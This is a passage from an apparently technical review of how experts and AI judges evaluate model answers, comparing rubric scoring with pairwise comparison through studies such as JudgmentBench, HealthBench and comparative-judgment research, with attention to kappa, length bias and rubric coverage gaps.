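The way a study counts ties also affects how much agreement it finds beyond chance. Suppose that experts call a fifth of pairs a tie and choose each side equally often in the rest. If only identical verdicts count as agreement, chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36, and an observed 71% gives a kappa of 0.55. If a tie against a choice counts as half an agreement, chance agreement is 0.52, and the same 71% gives a kappa of 0.40. Reported agreement on preferences is therefore hard to interpret unless the study states its rule for ties.

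Kappa for preferences also depends on whether researchers record verdicts by system or by position on the screen. For example, two physicians might each prefer system X to system Y in 90% of pairs and agree on 82% of pairs. If researchers record which system each physician preferred, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and kappa is zero. If they record left or right, with the order randomised, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.64. Both figures are correct. Kappa is zero in the first case because the physicians agree on which pairs are exceptions no more than chance would predict. The 0.64 reflects how often they pick the same answer, and this is closer to what an audit needs to know.

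In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared AI systems that simulate patients. Their raw agreement was substantial, but multi-rater kappa was −0.06. Most of their definite choices favoured the same system, so the agreement expected by chance was high. One physician, a gastroenterologist, also rated 22 of the 41 scenarios "comparable", most of them outside gastroenterology. Agreement was much higher on the other 19. A tie can therefore reflect a rater's lack of confidence as well as a belief that two answers are equally good.

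Even within one format, higher percentage agreement can come with a lower kappa. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked answers from five AI models as correct or incorrect. They agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B and 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B, but kappa was 0.62 for the smaller model and 0.66 for the larger one. Only 13.6% of the smaller model's answers were correct, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

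### The question matters more than the format

The physicians in Philipp and colleagues' study also rated how difficult each question was. Their mean kappa on correctness was 0.61 over all five models, but their agreement on difficulty was only 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure on which 0 is also chance level. The same physicians rated the same questions, but they had a reference answer only for correctness. To rate difficulty, they had to rely on their own sense of what a colleague would find hard.

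Experts can agree almost perfectly when a rubric leaves nothing to interpret. In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) describe a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks, such as preparing a report from blueprints, maps or radiographs. A task has 71 criteria on average, and each states the expected value, tolerance or property. For each of 50 tasks, three experts independently checked the same piece of AI-made work. Any two of them gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time (kappa 0.996).

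| What the experts judged | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual checks in MKA | 99.8% | 58% | 0.996 |
| Correctness of short medical answers, with a reference answer | 84% | about 59% | 0.61 |
| HealthBench consensus criteria | 77.5% | 65% | 0.36 |
| The better of two medical answers | 70% | 50% | 0.40 |

The top three rows all involve marking answers one at a time, and their kappa values range from 0.36 to nearly 1. The difference between the last two rows is tiny in comparison, and it comes from different physicians and different answers.

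Singh and colleagues restricted the study to criteria with high weights and removed some redundant checks that the work had passed. This would normally make agreement harder, so selection does not explain the MKA result. They attribute the near-unanimity to the checks being objective. Even for objective checks, 99.8% agreement is remarkably high. If the experts' mistakes were independent, it would mean that each expert made about one mistake in a thousand verdicts. A model grader agreed with the experts on 96.2% of these criteria, even though it could not see the source files.

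Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify HealthBench's criteria, and the models judged 70% to be normative, meaning that they require an evaluation rather than a check of fact. Experts disagreed somewhat more often on cases with more normative criteria, but this explained only about 1% of the variation. The effect may look small because most of the criteria are normative. The models also agreed only moderately on which criteria were normative, with a kappa of 0.43.

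Lind Pantzare notes in *Interrater reliability without external control* that examiners can raise agreement by constraining the questions and specifying the rubric closely. The risk is construct under-representation, where the test no longer covers everything it is meant to measure. Rubrics made up of checks like MKA's could carry the same risk.

For the headache patient, "the answer contains the words 'emergency department'" would produce far more agreement than "the answer makes the urgency clear", but it would also pass an answer that mentions the emergency department in its last line. Keeping only the HealthBench criteria with the highest agreement would cause the same problem. Physicians disagreed most often, on 30.0% of cases, over criteria about seeking context, and dropping those criteria would remove the test of whether a model asks for information it needs. Supplying the missing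 context in the request would also remove that test, because the model would no longer have any reason to ask.

Nor does agreement on what matters guarantee agreement on the marks, as the physicians' splits over HealthBench's consensus criteria show.

### Relative and absolute judgment in education

Examiners have faced the same choice for decades. When they grade essays freely, they differ in what they look for and in how strictly they mark. Thurstone's argument of 1927 for relative judgment suggests a remedy. Suppose examiner $k$ perceives the quality of essay $i$ as

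$$x_{ik} = q_i + s_k + e_{ik}$$

where $q_i$ is the essay's quality, $s_k$ is the examiner's leniency and $e_{ik}$ is the examiner's reaction to that particular essay. If the examiner compares essays 1 and 2, only the difference counts:

$$x_{1k} - x_{2k} = (q_1 - q_2) + (e_{1k} - e_{2k})$$

An expert's leniency doesn't affect which of two answers they prefer. Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024) add in *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing* that comparison should also reduce order effects, such as an average essay getting a better mark because it follows several poor ones.

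In HealthBench, differences in leniency account for only 2.4% of the variation in physicians' marks, so asking physicians to compare answers instead would probably do little to increase agreement. Most of their disagreement comes from their reactions to particular answers, which comparison doesn't remove. Leniency probably matters more on a long scale, such as the 1-to-9 ratings that Bao and colleagues collected from scientists, than in a choice between "met" and "not met".

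Rubrics restrict the examiner's freedom. Bouwer and colleagues cite a 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby, which found that rubrics combined with training are associated with acceptable reliability. They also cite studies in which examiners still interpreted and applied the same criteria differently.

Another problem is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a piece of work influences the marks on separate criteria, as Yang and colleagues note in their review of this research. An examiner impressed by a fluent essay may also mark its evidence generously. If other examiners are equally impressed, their marks for evidence will agree more, even though nobody has examined the evidence closely. The halo effect also means that eleven marks on one answer provide less information than eleven independent judgments would.

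Advocates of comparison have claimed much higher reliability for it. Barber, in *Five go marking an exam question*, reports claims of above 0.93 for adaptive comparative judgment, which chooses each new pair on the basis of earlier results, against 0.6 to 0.7 for conventional mark schemes. Bramley and others dispute these figures. They also measure something different from agreement between two raters. The usual measure, scale separation reliability, is the estimated share of the variation in final scores that reflects true differences between the essays:

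$$\text{reliability} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

Here $SD^2$ is the variance of the scores from the Bradley-Terry model, and $MSE$ is the average squared error of those scores. Each essay's score rests on many comparisons, usually by several judges, so the result can be high even when two judges often disagree.

In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) recalculated this measure for 101 sets of comparisons, about three quarters of them from education. The median was 0.91. They also split the judges randomly into two groups, fitted the model to each group's choices and correlated the two sets of scores. The median correlation was 0.79. Each group had only half the data, which lowers the correlation, and a standard correction for this raises the median to about 0.88.

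Kinnear and colleagues found that the number of comparisons per item was the best predictor of reliability. Verhavert and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2019 from 49 sets of comparisons in education. Kinnear and colleagues report that this earlier meta-analysis found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per item, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. They recommend at least 20, which usually gave 0.8 or more in their own data. Each comparison involves two items, so an auditor with ten answers to one request would need about 100 comparisons. The recommendation applies to forced choices, because they included only studies that did not allow ties.

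More comparisons do not help if the judges want different things. Three of the sets came from ordinary consumers tasting coffee, ice cream and pizza. Reliability stayed below 0.8 even though each product was compared over 100 times.

Rubric marking benefits from repetition too. If one rater's marks have reliability $\rho$, the average of $n$ raters has a reliability of

$$R_n = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

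If the HealthBench kappa of 0.36 is treated as the reliability of one physician's mark, the average of ten physicians' marks would have a reliability of 0.85. With the stricter figure of 0.25, it would still be 0.77. Comparing one examiner using a mark scheme with twenty judgments per essay is therefore biased against the mark scheme.

Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, compared the two methods on English essays from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. They checked how well comparative judgments and several examiners' marks predicted the pupils' results in other assessments. Marks predicted those results better when several examiners had marked each essay, and better still after a statistical adjustment. Benton and Gallacher conclude that the number of judgments can explain any advantage of comparison.

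### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

The very high figures have another cause, which is how adaptive comparative judgment chooses pairs. It pairs essays that seem close in quality, because comparing the best essay with the worst gives an examiner little information. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, simulated the procedure and found that it could produce a reliability above 0.8 from random data.

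Suppose every verdict is a coin toss. An essay that wins its first three comparisons by luck is then compared with other essays that also won by luck. If it wins again, the Bradley-Terry model counts this as a win over a strong essay and raises its score further. The scores of essays that lose by luck fall in the same way. The scores spread out as if the essays really differed, and the reliability formula counts much of that spread as true variation.

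Adaptive pairing also produces higher reliability figures with real judges. In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, Vitello and Bramley (2017) obtained a reliability of 0.97 for English essays with adaptive pairing, and 0.82 when judges compared every essay in a subset with every other. In a separate study without adaptive pairing, it was 0.70. Kinnear and colleagues found a smaller gap across many studies. Among those with fewer than 52 comparisons per item, reliability averaged 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), concerns about this effect led one company to make its pairing less adaptive and the largest platform, No More Marking, to stop investigating its own adaptive scheme.

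Random pairs avoid the inflation that adaptive pairing causes, and splitting the experts into two groups that judge independently gives a check that is easier to interpret. Adaptive pairing may still appeal to an auditor who wants to save expert time, for the same reasons it appealed to examiners.

### Agreement, accuracy and validity

An auditor can use the rate at which experts agree to estimate the highest accuracy a reward model could reach. Suppose any two experts agree on 70% of pairs, and the audit compares the reward model with one expert's choices at a time. At one extreme, all experts agree on 40% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. Even a perfect reward model would then match only 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, of the choices. At the other extreme, 82% of experts favour the same answer in every pair. Two experts would still agree on about 70% of pairs (0.82² + 0.18²), but a perfect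 reward model would match 82% of choices. The highest possible accuracy is therefore between 70% and 82%, so a reward model with 75% accuracy may be close to the limit. Comparing the model with the majority choice of several experts raises the limit if the majority is stable, but not for pairs on which experts are evenly divided.

Agreement rates don't show which format is more valid, because experts can agree for poor reasons under either. Experts would agree almost perfectly if a rubric asked only whether an answer has at least 300 words, or if they were told to choose the longer of two answers, but they would not be judging the medical content.

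For Vitello and Bramley's essays, the scores from the non-adaptive study had much lower reported reliability than the adaptive scores (0.70 against 0.97). Yet they correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the essay that the judges had compared and for a different essay by the same pupil. Choosing the procedure with the higher reliability would therefore have meant choosing the one whose scores correlated slightly less well with the examiner's marks.

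## Which format better recovers known differences in quality?

In JudgmentBench, the most direct test so far, pairwise comparisons recovered a known order of quality far better than rubrics did, but much of their advantage may come from a preference for longer answers. Yang and colleagues at Stanford built the benchmark with Snorkel AI, which sells expert-labelled data, and Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Practising lawyers applied both formats to the same legal tasks, judging answers that a model had written at three intended levels of quality.

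### Building quality into the answers

Neither format can serve as the standard for judging the other, so Yang and colleagues built differences in quality into the answers. They took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, Harvey's private collection of 100 tasks modelled on the work of large US law firms. One task asks for a signing and closing checklist for a share purchase, and another asks for counterarguments to a brief. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and other legal experts reviewed it. Answers gain points for substance, structure and style, and lose points for faults such as invented facts.

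Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. Where a task came with documents, the model received the ten passages most relevant to the request. It also received a profile of six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment (willingness to take a position) and nuance. The researchers set all six to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". They generated 50 answers per task at each level so that the results would not depend on one unusually good or bad answer.

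The method assumes that a model told to be "intermediate" writes worse answers than one told to be "excellent". Yang and colleagues checked this in two ways. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed several ways to vary answer quality and thought the differences produced by prompting realistically reflected junior lawyers' work. GPT-5.4 then compared pairs of answers, and preferred "excellent" to "good" in 69 of 100 pairs and "good" to "intermediate" in 67 of 100. With some other methods, such as using models of different sizes, its preferences matched the intended order in up to 90% of pairs, but the researchers wanted a test in which the better answer was not obvious.

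The check with GPT-5.4 slightly favours pairwise comparison because it confirmed that a judge comparing two answers could detect the difference between the levels. Yang and colleagues report no such check for rubric scoring before the lawyers began. If only a checklist could reveal a change in quality, that change would probably have failed the GPT-5.4 check.

The study had 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven took part through pro bono programmes at the two large US firms where they worked, and Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. Each lawyer did the tasks in random order and alternated between formats, so nobody used both on the same task. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level, and either scored all three against the rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. Lawyers could not declare a tie and were told to follow even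 a slight preference that felt like a coin toss. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

### Two measures of the same judgments

| | Comparisons | Rubrics | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate per judgment | 66.9% | 54.2% | 50% |
| Rank correlation after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes | |

The win rate is the share of pairs in which a lawyer favoured the answer from the higher level. With rubrics, the lawyer favours the answer they give the higher total score, and a tie counts as half a win. The two formats' win rates differ by 12.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6).

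The rank correlation combines all the lawyers' judgments on a task before checking the order. Yang and colleagues ranked the levels by Bradley-Terry strength for comparisons and by average score for rubrics. They then calculated Spearman's correlation between the intended order and the recovered one:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of levels, which is three, and $d$ is the difference between a level's intended rank and its recovered rank. The correct order gives 1, swapping two neighbouring levels gives 0.5, and the reverse order gives −1. An average of 0.908 therefore means the pooled choices put the levels in the right order on most tasks. The rubrics' average of 0.150 is only slightly better than ordering the levels at random.

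A correlation of 0.908 sounds far more impressive than a win rate of 66.9%, yet both come from the same choices. The 30 tasks have three pairs of levels each, so there are 1,530 / 90 = 17 choices per pair of levels. If each choice is right 66.9% of the time and the lawyers' errors are independent, the probability that a majority of the 17 is right is

$$\sum_{k=9}^{17} \binom{17}{k}\, 0.669^k \, 0.331^{17-k} \approx 0.93$$

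The results are close to this. The pooled choices put "good" above "intermediate" on 93% of tasks, "excellent" above "good" on 83%, and "excellent" above "intermediate" on 97%. Individual choices were still wrong a third of the time, so the high correlation mainly shows that the lawyers' errors cancelled out. As Yang and colleagues explained in a talk on the study, even lawyers who were right only 51% of the time would produce a perfect ranking if there were enough of them. At that accuracy, though, each pair of levels would need almost 7,000 choices for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

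For rubrics, the same calculation with a win rate of 54.2% predicts that the majority would be right about 64% of the time. Average rubric scores put the levels in the right order on 60%, 53% and 57% of tasks for the same three pairs. These rates are slightly lower than predicted, but with only 30 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

If the shortfall is real, hiring more lawyers would not remove it. Pooling their judgments cancels random errors, such as one lawyer overlooking a sentence, but not systematic ones. Suppose a rubric gives a point for every contract clause an answer quotes, and the "good" answers quote more clauses than the "excellent" ones. A thousand lawyers who mark accurately will then all score the "good" answers higher. Comparisons can have systematic errors too, for example if most lawyers prefer whichever answer looks more thorough.

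An auditor who wants to know which of two policies writes better answers overall can pool many judgments, and the rank correlation shows how well that works. But a test of a reward model often uses a single judgment on each pair, and then the win rate matters more. A reward model that always gave the higher reward to the answer from the higher level would match the lawyers' choices 66.9% of the time, but it would match the order implied by their rubric scores only 54.2% of the time, barely above chance.

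Each comparison also took about 40% as much time as a rubric score. With three answers, each format needs three judgments, so comparisons save time. With ten answers, a lawyer needs ten rubric scores, or about 47 minutes at the median time, while comparing all 45 pairs takes about 86 minutes. These figures exclude the time spent writing the rubric.

### Why the rubric scores barely separated the levels

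Most criteria did not distinguish between the levels. Yang and colleagues compared the marks that answers from different levels received on each criterion that awards points. About three-quarters of these comparisons were ties. Even when an "excellent" answer was compared with an "intermediate" one, the excellent answer earned more points in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%.

The way the answers were made may explain many of the ties. All three levels of an answer drew on the same ten passages, so all three would probably fail a criterion that required a fact missing from the passages and meet one that required a prominent fact. According to the talk, the rubric for one task awards points for mentioning particular phrases from a witness's testimony. Telling a model to show more depth and nuance may not change which phrases it mentions.

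Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Total scores were spread over the whole range, so the problem was not that every answer scored close to full marks. When Yang and colleagues removed deductions from the lawyers' scores, the share of tasks on which "excellent" ranked above "intermediate" rose only from 57% to 63%, so deductions were not the main cause either.

More than one lawyer scored the same answer on 206 occasions, and their agreement was 0.442, which Yang and colleagues describe as moderate. The rubric scores therefore reflected differences that more than one lawyer could see, but those differences had little to do with the answers' intended levels of quality.

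There is no equivalent figure for comparisons, because lawyers judged the same pair of answers only three times. The 66.2% agreement with colleagues' majority choice measures how often a lawyer preferred the same level as most colleagues, such as "excellent" over "good", though those colleagues had usually read different answers. Any two lawyers favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time. If each were independently right 66.9% of the time, they would agree on 0.669² + 0.331², or 55.7%. The match suggests that the lawyers' errors were largely independent, which is why pooling their choices worked so well.

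### The better answer was nearly always the longer one

In 99.3% of the pairs that lawyers compared, the higher-level answer was also longer. The typical "excellent" answer was about twice as long as the "intermediate" answer to the same task. A program that always picked the longer answer would therefore have recovered the intended order far better than the lawyers did. This makes the lawyers' 66.9% hard to interpret, because lawyers who could not recognise better legal work but moderately preferred long answers would have produced the same result.

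To separate length from the other differences, Yang and colleagues asked some of the lawyers to judge altered versions of pairs they had already compared. They kept the "excellent" answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the "excellent" one by as many words as it had been shorter. If the "excellent" answer had 2,000 words and the "intermediate" one 1,000, the target for the rewrite was 3,000. The instructions for quality stayed the same. Twelve lawyers made 300 judgments.

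| Pair | Judgments | "Excellent" preferred, original lengths | "Excellent" preferred, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Excellent" and "intermediate" | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| "Excellent" and "good" | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

When the weaker answer was longer, the lawyers chose it more than half the time. Their preference for "excellent" answers fell by 26.7 points (confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1).

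Yang and colleagues used a simple model to estimate how much of the original preference was tied to length. Let $L$ be the advantage of being longer, and $Q$ the advantage an "excellent" answer has for all other reasons:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $L$, and adding them gives $Q$:

$$L = \frac{0.703 - 0.437}{2} = 0.133, \qquad Q = \frac{0.703 + 0.437}{2} - 0.5 = 0.070$$

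The lawyers' original preference exceeded chance by 20.3 points, of which 13.3 were therefore tied to length and 7.0 were not. If the two answers had been equally long, the lawyers would have preferred the "excellent" one about 57% of the time. The confidence interval for the 7.0 points runs from 0.7 to 13.2, so the true figure could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. The uncertainty may be even greater, because the interval does not account for similarities between judgments on the same task.

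The model is valid only if being longer helps an "excellent" answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and if the rewriting changed nothing except length. The second assumption is doubtful, because a language model that has to triple the length of an answer may add useful analysis or padding. If the new material improved the weaker answers enough to shift 10% of the lawyers' choices toward them, length would account for only 8.3 points, and the "excellent" answer would win 62% of the time at equal length. If padding made the weaker answers worse by the same amount, length would account for 18.3 points, and the "excellent" answer would win 52% of the time at equal length.

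The estimate also does not show that the lawyers were biased. Legal work often has to be long to cover exceptions, competing interpretations and consequences for the client, and completeness was one of the six qualities the prompt varied. A lawyer who prefers the longer answer because it deals with one more exception is judging quality. Making the two answers equally long would then remove part of the difference the experiment was meant to test.

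The lawyers chose the better answer in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest differences in length (up to 337 words) and 65.7% of those with the largest (962 words or more). This also fits poorly with a simple bias towards length, which would probably have made their preference grow with the difference. But Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have responded to which answer was longer and not to how much longer it was.

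The 57% is not directly comparable with the rubrics' 54.2%. It comes from 12 of the 51 lawyers, and mostly from pairs with the widest gap in intended quality. The rubric figure comes from the original answers, in which the better answer was also longer, and the follow-up did not include rubric scores for the rewritten answers. Rubrics might do worse than 54.2% if the lengths were reversed. The two figures therefore do not establish that the formats are almost equally good once length is controlled, but they do show that the advantage of 12.7 points could shrink to very little.

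The better answer was nearly always the longer one, so a win rate of 54.2% means that rubric scoring gave longer answers only a slight advantage. The rubrics may have missed real quality that the lawyers could see or, more favourably, they may have ignored length that shouldn't have counted. Deciding between these explanations would require answers that vary in quality and length separately.

The seven lawyers with 20 or more years' experience chose the better answer 55.7% of the time, and their rubric scores were no better than chance. Lawyers with four to seven years' experience chose the better answer 74.3% of the time. In the talk, Yang attributed a similar pattern in the rank correlations to differences in the number of judgments per lawyer, but win rates do not depend on that number. Seven lawyers are too few to support a firm conclusion. If the pattern holds in a larger group, it may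 be because senior lawyers do not share the prompt's idea of excellence and, for example, want shorter answers.

### AI judges and irrelevant features

Yang and colleagues also gave the lawyers' tasks to eight AI models. All eight recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by scoring them against the rubric.

| Judge | Win rate, comparisons | Win rate, rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
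| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

This does not independently support comparison, because the length problem applies here too. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the better answer in 89% of pairs, so it must also have chosen the longer answer in nearly nine out of ten. The researchers ran the length reversal only with lawyers.

GPT-5.4's rubric scores favoured the worse answer more often than the better one because of the deductions. Its average positive points rose from 9.4 for "intermediate" answers to 9.9 for "good" and 10.3 for "excellent", but average deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, leaving totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. GPT-5.4 had to count every occurrence of a fault, and a longer answer has room for more of them. Without the deductions, the share of tasks on which "excellent" ranked above "intermediate" rose from 37% to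 83%. That rise may partly reflect length, because a longer answer has more chances to earn points and, without deductions, cannot lose any.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant features sway AI judges more when they compare answers (pairwise judging) or when they score each answer alone (pointwise judging). The judges were four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For MT-Bench, a set of general questions with answers from several models, the researchers first recorded which of two answers each judge preferred. They then told another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, while leaving the facts and any mistakes unchanged. The judges preferred the rewritten answer in about 35% of pairs when they compared the two, but in only 9% when they scored each from 1 to 7.

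Some of those reversals may have been justified, because MT-Bench answers have no objective ranking and a stronger model's rewrite could make a clumsy answer clearer without changing its facts. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the judges had to assess only whether an answer followed formatting instructions that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. When two answers followed all the instructions equally well, the judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time. In direct comparisons, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties, and they tended to favour the answer with the irrelevant feature.

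When one answer broke an instruction, pointwise scores identified the better answer about as often after the researchers had made the worse one more assertive. The accuracy of pairwise comparisons dropped sharply, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two of the three instructions. Pointwise scores on this task were therefore sensitive to real faults but little affected by tone, which suggests that they don't resist irrelevant features simply because they are too coarse to register small differences. However, broken formatting rules are much easier to identify than weak legal reasoning, so the result may not carry over to expert work.

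Requiring judges to choose a winner may be part of the problem. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave two sets of answers average scores that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale, and neither difference was statistically significant. When the models had to choose, they still picked winners, but often changed their choice when asked again. The lawyers in JudgmentBench also had to choose a winner. When two answers are about equally good, a small difference in length or tone can decide the choice.

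Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, gives a reason to prefer comparison. The study measures how reliably AI judges rank other AI systems, and the argument resembles the one about pooling lawyers' judgments. Suppose one judge has a particular liking for one system's style. Adding more questions will measure that liking more precisely but will not remove it. With a single judge and an unlimited number of questions, reliability can rise only to

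$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between systems that all judges see, and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance that comes from judges favouring different systems. When six current AI judges scored answers from 0 to 5 with a general rubric, this ceiling was between 0.80 and 0.93 on four sets of questions. With three more judges, including a deliberately weak one, it fell to between 0.60 and 0.79. When judges compared answers, it was 0.986, though this estimate rests on only 11 systems. The answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often than the same answer shown second, a bias that cancels out if each judge sees both orders.

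Anand's result is compatible with that of Tripathi and colleagues, because the ceiling depends on whether judges agree with each other, and a shared preference for assertive answers counts as agreement.

None of these studies of AI judges compared expert rubrics with expert preferences. Tripathi and colleagues used a single score for an entire answer, and Anand used the same rubric for every question, whereas an expert rubric lists separate criteria for one particular request. Tone should have little effect on whether a judge marks a criterion such as "states the filing deadline" as met. Expert rubrics may therefore resist irrelevant features better than the pointwise scores in these studies, but none of the studies tested this.

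### How far the result applies to other rubrics

In *SoK*, an independent review of research on grading legal answers, Nagl (2026) considers comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics for ranking answers. But Nagl objects that the prompts in JudgmentBench moved all six qualities up or down together. Real answers tend to differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to capture those differences. For example, one lawyer may spot a problem with a merger but explain it badly, while another writes a polished memo that misses it.

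Yang and colleagues tested part of this objection. They generated answers with mixed profiles, such as excellent depth with intermediate precision, and had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs in which one profile was better on average. The better profile won 58% of the time with comparisons and 45% with rubrics, about the same gap as for neighbouring levels in the original answers. Mixing the qualities therefore made no clear difference for this judge. They did not repeat the test with lawyers, and the answers with the better profile were probably still longer. A mixed profile also doesn't control whether an answer covers a particular legal issue.

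Nagl also points out that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. In the talk, Yang defended them as more rigorous than usual because Harvey's experts had written them, but agreed that a full answer would require comparing preferences with the best possible rubrics. In the later version of the study, Harvey explained the purpose of 84 criteria from five rubrics, and 67 of them matched at least one of the six qualities that the prompts varied. Most of these concerned completeness. The rubrics were therefore relevant to the intended differences, but probably gave little weight to depth, judgment and nuance. A rubric that covered those qualities might have separated the levels better, but lawyers might have found it harder to apply consistently.

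Results from student exams are more favourable to rubrics. Nagl describes a study in which GPT-5 graded 205 student answers from four US law school exams. With a condensed version of the professor's rubric, its scores correlated with the professor's grades at 0.78 to 0.93, and comparing answers using the rubric did no better. The answers differed naturally, since students spotted different issues and made different mistakes. But using the professor's own grades as the standard favours the professor's rubric, much as the check with GPT-5.4 favoured comparison in JudgmentBench.

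JudgmentBench therefore provides good evidence against assuming that a rubric will rank answers by overall quality just because experts wrote it. The evidence comes from 30 US commercial law tasks, with answers from a single model that had the same source material at every level. It is much weaker evidence about answers that differ in one important fact that a single criterion can check, such as the painkiller dose in the headache example. Before using a rubric in an audit, an auditor could have experts mark a few answers that differ in the ways the audit is meant to detect, and count how many criteria distinguish them.

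## What do expert rubrics leave out?

Expert rubrics can leave out errors their authors did not expect and qualities that experts recognise but struggle to put into words. What a rubric leaves out also depends on who writes it. Two experts may write very different rubrics for the same request, even if they mark answers almost identically when they share a rubric.

### Two clinicians, two rubrics

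Studies of agreement usually give all raters the same criteria, so they can't show whether another expert would have written different ones. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*. They evaluated Hyperscribe, Canvas Medical's AI system for turning recordings of medical visits into notes in the patient's record. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics for 823 cases, with two working independently on each case.

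Before writing a rubric, each clinician compared three to five of Hyperscribe's notes on the case and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote weighted criteria, typically about five. An AI model scored both notes against the rubric three times, and the researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. Of the 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. The other 47% did not reliably rank the clinician's best note above the worst, although some may have been early drafts and the AI scorer may have caused some of the failures.

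For each of seven versions of Hyperscribe, the AI model then scored ten notes per case against both clinicians' rubrics. Shah and colleagues measured how similarly the two rubrics ranked the ten notes with Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of notes that both rubrics put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

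The median tau was between 0.47 and 0.57 for the first four versions and between 0.38 and 0.43 for the last three. Ten notes make 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.57 means that the rubrics order roughly 10 pairs differently, and a tau of 0.38 means roughly 14. The AI scorer explains little of this disagreement, because it usually gave the same score when it marked a note twice against the same rubric. Rubrics written from scratch might differ even more, because every rubric here had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating the patient's existing record, and clinicians could start from a ready-made draft. A low tau could mean either that clinicians wanted different things from a note or that they wanted the same things but listed different ones.

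Shah and colleagues attribute the drop in tau to what they call ceiling compression. The median score rose from about 84% to 95%, and at least a quarter of the later notes scored 100%. When nearly all notes are good, their order depends on small differences. This probably explains part of the drop, but agreement between the clinicians' rubrics and rubrics written by an AI model rose slightly, from 0.34–0.44 to 0.42–0.46. The researchers credit better AI rubrics, yet the model wrote only one rubric per case, so only the notes changed. The clinicians may also have aimed their criteria at faults in the notes they had seen, while later versions had different faults. An auditor who reuses a rubric while the policy is still in training also risks missing new faults.

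Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) compared independently written rubrics on a much smaller scale in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*. Three people with experience of grading business-school work each wrote rubrics for the same ten case-study questions. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two people's rubrics for the same question differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria. Because this measure only compares length, two rubrics with ten criteria each would show no difference even if they had no criteria in common.

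Three people marked each AI-written answer, each using their own rubric, and only 47% of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other. For one answer, the scores ranged from 0% to 100%. The scores differed even though all three people could read the instructor's solution. Some of the difference may come from how strictly each person marked.

### Kinds of coverage gap

A coverage gap is an aspect of quality that experts care about but the rubric does not score. A rubric can also score the right aspect wrongly, which affects an audit in much the same way.

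The most dangerous gaps in a rubric are the faults it doesn't list. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. Without using the rubric criteria, another model inserted one error into each answer, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or false reassurance about urgent symptoms. The rubric score often stayed the same, and in one example it barely changed when a dose was a hundred times too high. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked 117 of the altered answers. In 80% of their reviews, they concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

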